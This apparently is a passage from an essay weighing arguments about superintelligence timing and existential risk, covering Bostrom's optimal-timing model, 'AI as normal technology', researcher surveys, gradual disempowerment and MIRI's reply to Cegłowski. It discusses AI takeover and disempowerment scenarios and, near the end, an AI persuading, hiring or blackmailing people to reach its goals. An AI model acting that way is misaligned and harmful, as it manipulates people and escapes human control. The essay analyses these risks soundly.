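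The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the highest acceptable risk at 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the figure would be 67%.

People can also wait for AI to become safer, but with an average of 40 years left to live, they have roughly a 2.5% chance of dying during each year they wait. If the risk that AI kills everybody starts at 20% and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. That barely offsets the chance of dying during it, so the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and at 80% it is 13.8 years. In all three cases, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, because waiting any longer would lose more years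 of life than it saved.

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, so Bostrom also tries giving later years less weight. This makes little difference in many of the middle cases but reverses some of the others. For example, with a 50% risk and no safety progress, launching at once is best in the basic model, but never launching is best if people discount the future by 3% a year. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable do. If medicine were about to slow ageing without superintelligence, waiting 50 years might be sensible, because most people could expect to live to see the result.

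Under many of the assumptions Bostrom considers, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the real system. But he warns that a badly designed pause could drive the work underground or turn into a permanent ban, which would be a plateau if it lasted.

The model largely assumes the two-outcome picture. A launch either kills everyone or succeeds, with no outcome in which people survive but gradually lose control or live in misery. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may arrive through many small steps rather than a single launch, and he says that his analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. Clark (2026) was more definite in the headline of his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445*, writing that superintelligence could save and extend lives,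 "so we should go for it".

The largest omission is future generations. Bostrom planned to cover them but left the subject for a later paper, which he says he may never write. Including them could reverse the advice. In *Superintelligence* he estimated that the reachable universe could support around 10³⁵ human lives, even if people lived only on planets and for only a century each. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then save 10³³ lives on average, more than 10²³ times the number of people now alive. By that estimate, even a very small improvement in safety would justify a delay long enough for everyone alive today to die of old age.

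## Objections to the two-outcome picture, and the replies

Urban's forecast that people will leave the beam around 2060 depends on superintelligence arriving soon and changing everything at once. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree with this picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that AI's biggest effects on the economy and society will take decades. They object to the wider idea, citing Bostrom as an example, but their objection weakens Urban's forecast more because he gives a date.

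Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word doesn't imply a minor effect, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and people and organisations adopting those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. For example, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that an AI can't remove limits of this kind by improving its own design.

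Progress in 2026 has been fast enough to test this view. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR estimated Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026).

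Narayanan and Kapoor also expect rapid progress in capabilities, so these developments don't refute them. The disagreement is over whether a capable enough AI could get around the slower stages. Narayanan points to programming, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it isn't clear that users are much better off. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues similarly in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that AI does help to improve AI but won't cause a fast takeoff.

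All of this evidence comes from systems that still need people somewhere in the process. Narayanan accepts that humans could lose control if AI built its own successors without any human involvement, and he wants governments to regulate such development. He and Urban therefore disagree partly about whether people will allow it to happen.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome for the foreseeable future and say they don't know what comes after it, so they don't claim that the middle will last. If they are right, Urban's timetable is wrong, but Bostrom's long-run argument is unaffected. To challenge that argument, they would need to give a reason why the chance of leaving the middle would keep shrinking quickly forever, and they don't give one.

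### What AI researchers expect

Urban groups the outcomes that Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected into good, neutral and bad. Müller and Bostrom had offered five options, and the full results fit the two-outcome picture less well.

They invited 549 people and received 170 replies. Of these, 72 came from people at AGI conferences and 43 from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Another 26 came from members of a Greek AI association and 29 from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors. Respondents had to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and then divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity in the long run. The worst option was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". These are the average answers:

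| Respondents | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Two extremes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% | 42% |
| AGI conferences | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% | 52% |
| Most-cited authors | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% | 28% |

The respondents as a whole gave the three moderate outcomes a combined probability of 58%, and the most-cited authors gave them 72%, although the question was about human-level AI rather than superintelligence.

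AI Impacts asked a nearly identical question in a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It described the worst outcome as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The average probability for this was 9%, about half the average in the earlier survey, and the median was 5%. The 9% is close to the 8% from the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which suggests that respondents from the AGI conferences had raised the earlier average. About 68% of the 2023 respondents thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. They answered three years ago, before AI began to speed up its own development as much as METR now estimates, and AI Impacts didn't ask them whether a moderate outcome would last.

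### A slow fall

Urban compares the arrival of superintelligence to hitting a tripwire. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this kind of story "decisive" because one abrupt event settles humanity's fate. Kasirzadeh is mainly answering academic writers such as Bostrom and Toby Ord, but her description closely fits Urban's Turry story. Her alternative is "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer absorb a shock.

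She imagines the world in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals break into networked household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to deal with. For example, people who no longer trust any source of information can't easily agree on what to do about unemployment. Then a triggering event, which a healthier society might have survived, causes a collapse from which nobody recovers.

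Kasirzadeh differs from Urban more on how a catastrophe would happen than on how it would end. Her scenario still ends in collapse, although some people could survive it. If she is right, Urban's readers are watching for the wrong warning signs, and harms that look only social could be early stages of an existential catastrophe.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a decline that could happen without a final shock. They argue that governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on them, as governments do for taxes, and that AI could remove this dependence.

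Most governments depend largely on money from their citizens' work, so they have a reason to keep people educated, productive and willing to cooperate. If companies replace most workers with AI, wages disappear and the government taxes AI profits instead, so it loses little revenue if schools get worse. The government pays an income to people without wages, which keeps them out of poverty but makes them dependent on a state that no longer needs their work. They can still protest. In the past, a government that wanted to crush a protest needed soldiers and police officers, who might refuse. If AI does that work too, the government has much less to fear. Elections may continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI in deciding which laws to pass and in interpreting the existing ones.

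This could happen without anyone seizing power, even if every AI does what its owner asks. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it is inevitable. Norway has remained democratic despite its large oil revenue, though it was a democracy before it found oil. The decline in wages is also still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of the American economy has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

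Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. In "absolute" disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and this could end in extinction. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have little say over what happens. The researchers count a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards never fall.

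Relative disempowerment doesn't fit easily on the beam. People are alive, but their survival depends on systems that don't need them. If there is even a small fixed chance each century that those systems stop looking after them, they will eventually go extinct. If the systems protect them reliably forever, humanity has reached what Urban calls species immortality, but has no power over its own future.

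Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes things worse. People organise, strike, vote and fight, and he thinks their resistance could divert or reverse the decline. He also points out that expectations themselves affect events. Customers who believe a bank will fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and fear of superintelligence could similarly set off a major social conflict before any such machine exists.

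Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argue that companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion, so resistance would weaken just as people needed it more. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect more than one path, but he doesn't show that resistance would usually succeed. His argument also applies to Urban, whose post asks people to talk about AI but treats the fall from the beam as something a machine does to them.

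### More than one way to survive

Bostrom never limited existential risk to extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted existential disasters into four groups:

- A "bang" is sudden extinction, whether by accident or on purpose. Turry causes one.
- In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity.
- In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
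- A "whimper" is a posthuman civilisation that gradually loses almost everything people value.

Only the first of these has to involve sudden extinction. A civilisation could suffer a shriek and survive for billions of years, so the good side of Urban's beam includes some futures that Bostrom counts as existential catastrophes.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi go further, questioning whether even Bostrom's broader division, between existential catastrophe and everything else, captures most of what matters. They reject "Dichotomy", the view that the future will almost certainly be either nearly worthless or extremely good. Bostrom had written that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", and he suggested that many fairly good civilisations would gradually approach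 the best one.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that terrorists will use engineered diseases to kill everyone this century. A strong world government would prevent this, but would also make civilisation permanently 5% worse by reducing freedom and diversity. If the best available future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, doing nothing has an expected value of 99 and the government has an expected value of 95. Someone who cared only about existential risk would choose the government, even though its expected value is 4 points lower.

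MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy. The first is that civilisations above a certain moral standard are drawn toward the best possible society. They reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the world might work out what is right and not care, or might avoid hearing any argument that could change his mind.

The second defence is that there is a limit to how good the future can be. A hundred billion happy, free people living at peace on a restored Earth may be close to that limit, so nearly any decent future would count as excellent. But MacAskill and Assadi see no such limit on how bad the future can be. A solar system full of suffering would be much worse if it were ten times larger, so bad futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

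According to the third defence, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than most others, so any civilisation that missed it would achieve almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi don't know whether this is true, but they reply that different groups might control different parts of space. If people who pursued the best use held 30% of the resources and everyone else produced little of value, the future would be about 30% as good as it could be. Their borders might also be permanent, because star systems are so far apart that even a much stronger attacker could struggle to capture one.

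This last point is their best, but it requires several groups to keep some power, which Urban's singleton would prevent. Even a single ruler could divide resources between good and selfish purposes, so Dichotomy would still need an argument that rulers almost always go to one extreme.

MacAskill and Assadi's case is less conclusive against a weaker version of the idea. Perhaps most permanent mistakes would destroy more than nine tenths of the future's potential value. Some futures would still fall in the middle, but avoiding a few terrible mistakes would matter most. Their argument from uncertainty helps only a little here. They point out that somebody who is unsure whether futures cluster at two extremes should give some probability to the middle, but how much depends on how unsure they are.

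Forethought, the research organisation that published their paper, gives another calculation, which assumes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that a typical surviving future is only 10% as good as it could be. On these assumptions, removing all risk of extinction would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of the missing 90%, or 72%. Making the future ideal may be far harder than preventing extinction, but the calculation shows how much a picture based on survival alone can leave out.

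MacAskill and Assadi don't dispute Urban's view that people alive now may settle something permanently. They think values, institutions or the distribution of power are at least as likely to be locked in this century as humanity is to go extinct. This might happen because AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely. In their view, many lasting outcomes are possible, and people should care which one they reach even if humanity survives in all of them.

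### The comparison with religion

Other critics have been more suspicious of the kind of story Urban tells. In a 2016 talk, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski compared belief in superintelligence to a religion, as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had done with belief in AI more generally. He was attacking the wider idea of superintelligence, and Bostrom's argument in particular. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, from the institute that Muehlhauser once ran, summarises his broader worry that people have often believed the world was about to change completely, and that most of them were wrong and harmed themselves by acting on it.

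Urban's post fits this pattern better than Bostrom's papers do. It has an approaching day of judgment, eternal life for the fortunate and destruction for everyone else. Urban is also open about his hopes, writing of Kurzweil that "I badly want him to be right". This helps explain why readers found the post so gripping, and why Urban moves so easily from the survival of the species to his own escape from death.

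The failure of past prophecies doesn't show that this claim is false. MIRI replies that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and we have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. MIRI has an interest in the answer, since its work matters most if the danger is real, but the logic is sound. Past failures are a good reason to ask for strong evidence before believing the next prophecy, but they don't show whether a particular machine will be controllable.

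Cegłowski also argued, in MIRI's paraphrase, that superintelligence might not bring much power over people, since Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than a cat but could not easily have made one do what he wanted. MIRI answers that people are easier to influence than cats, because they can be persuaded, hired or blackmailed in writing, and that an AI with an internet connection could pay somebody to put the cat in its carrier. Cegłowski's other example was of intelligence without ambition, a brilliant roommate who mostly played video games. MIRI agrees that developers might be able to build AI with limited goals, but doubts that they will by default, because there is more money in systems that do more.

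MIRI also listed five beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would make Cegłowski's case much more persuasive. One was that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop with "doubling times closer to weeks than to years". METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence that such a loop has begun, but a company that makes two years' progress in one is still advancing far more slowly than Urban's machine, which goes from a four-year-old's understanding to superintelligence in an afternoon.
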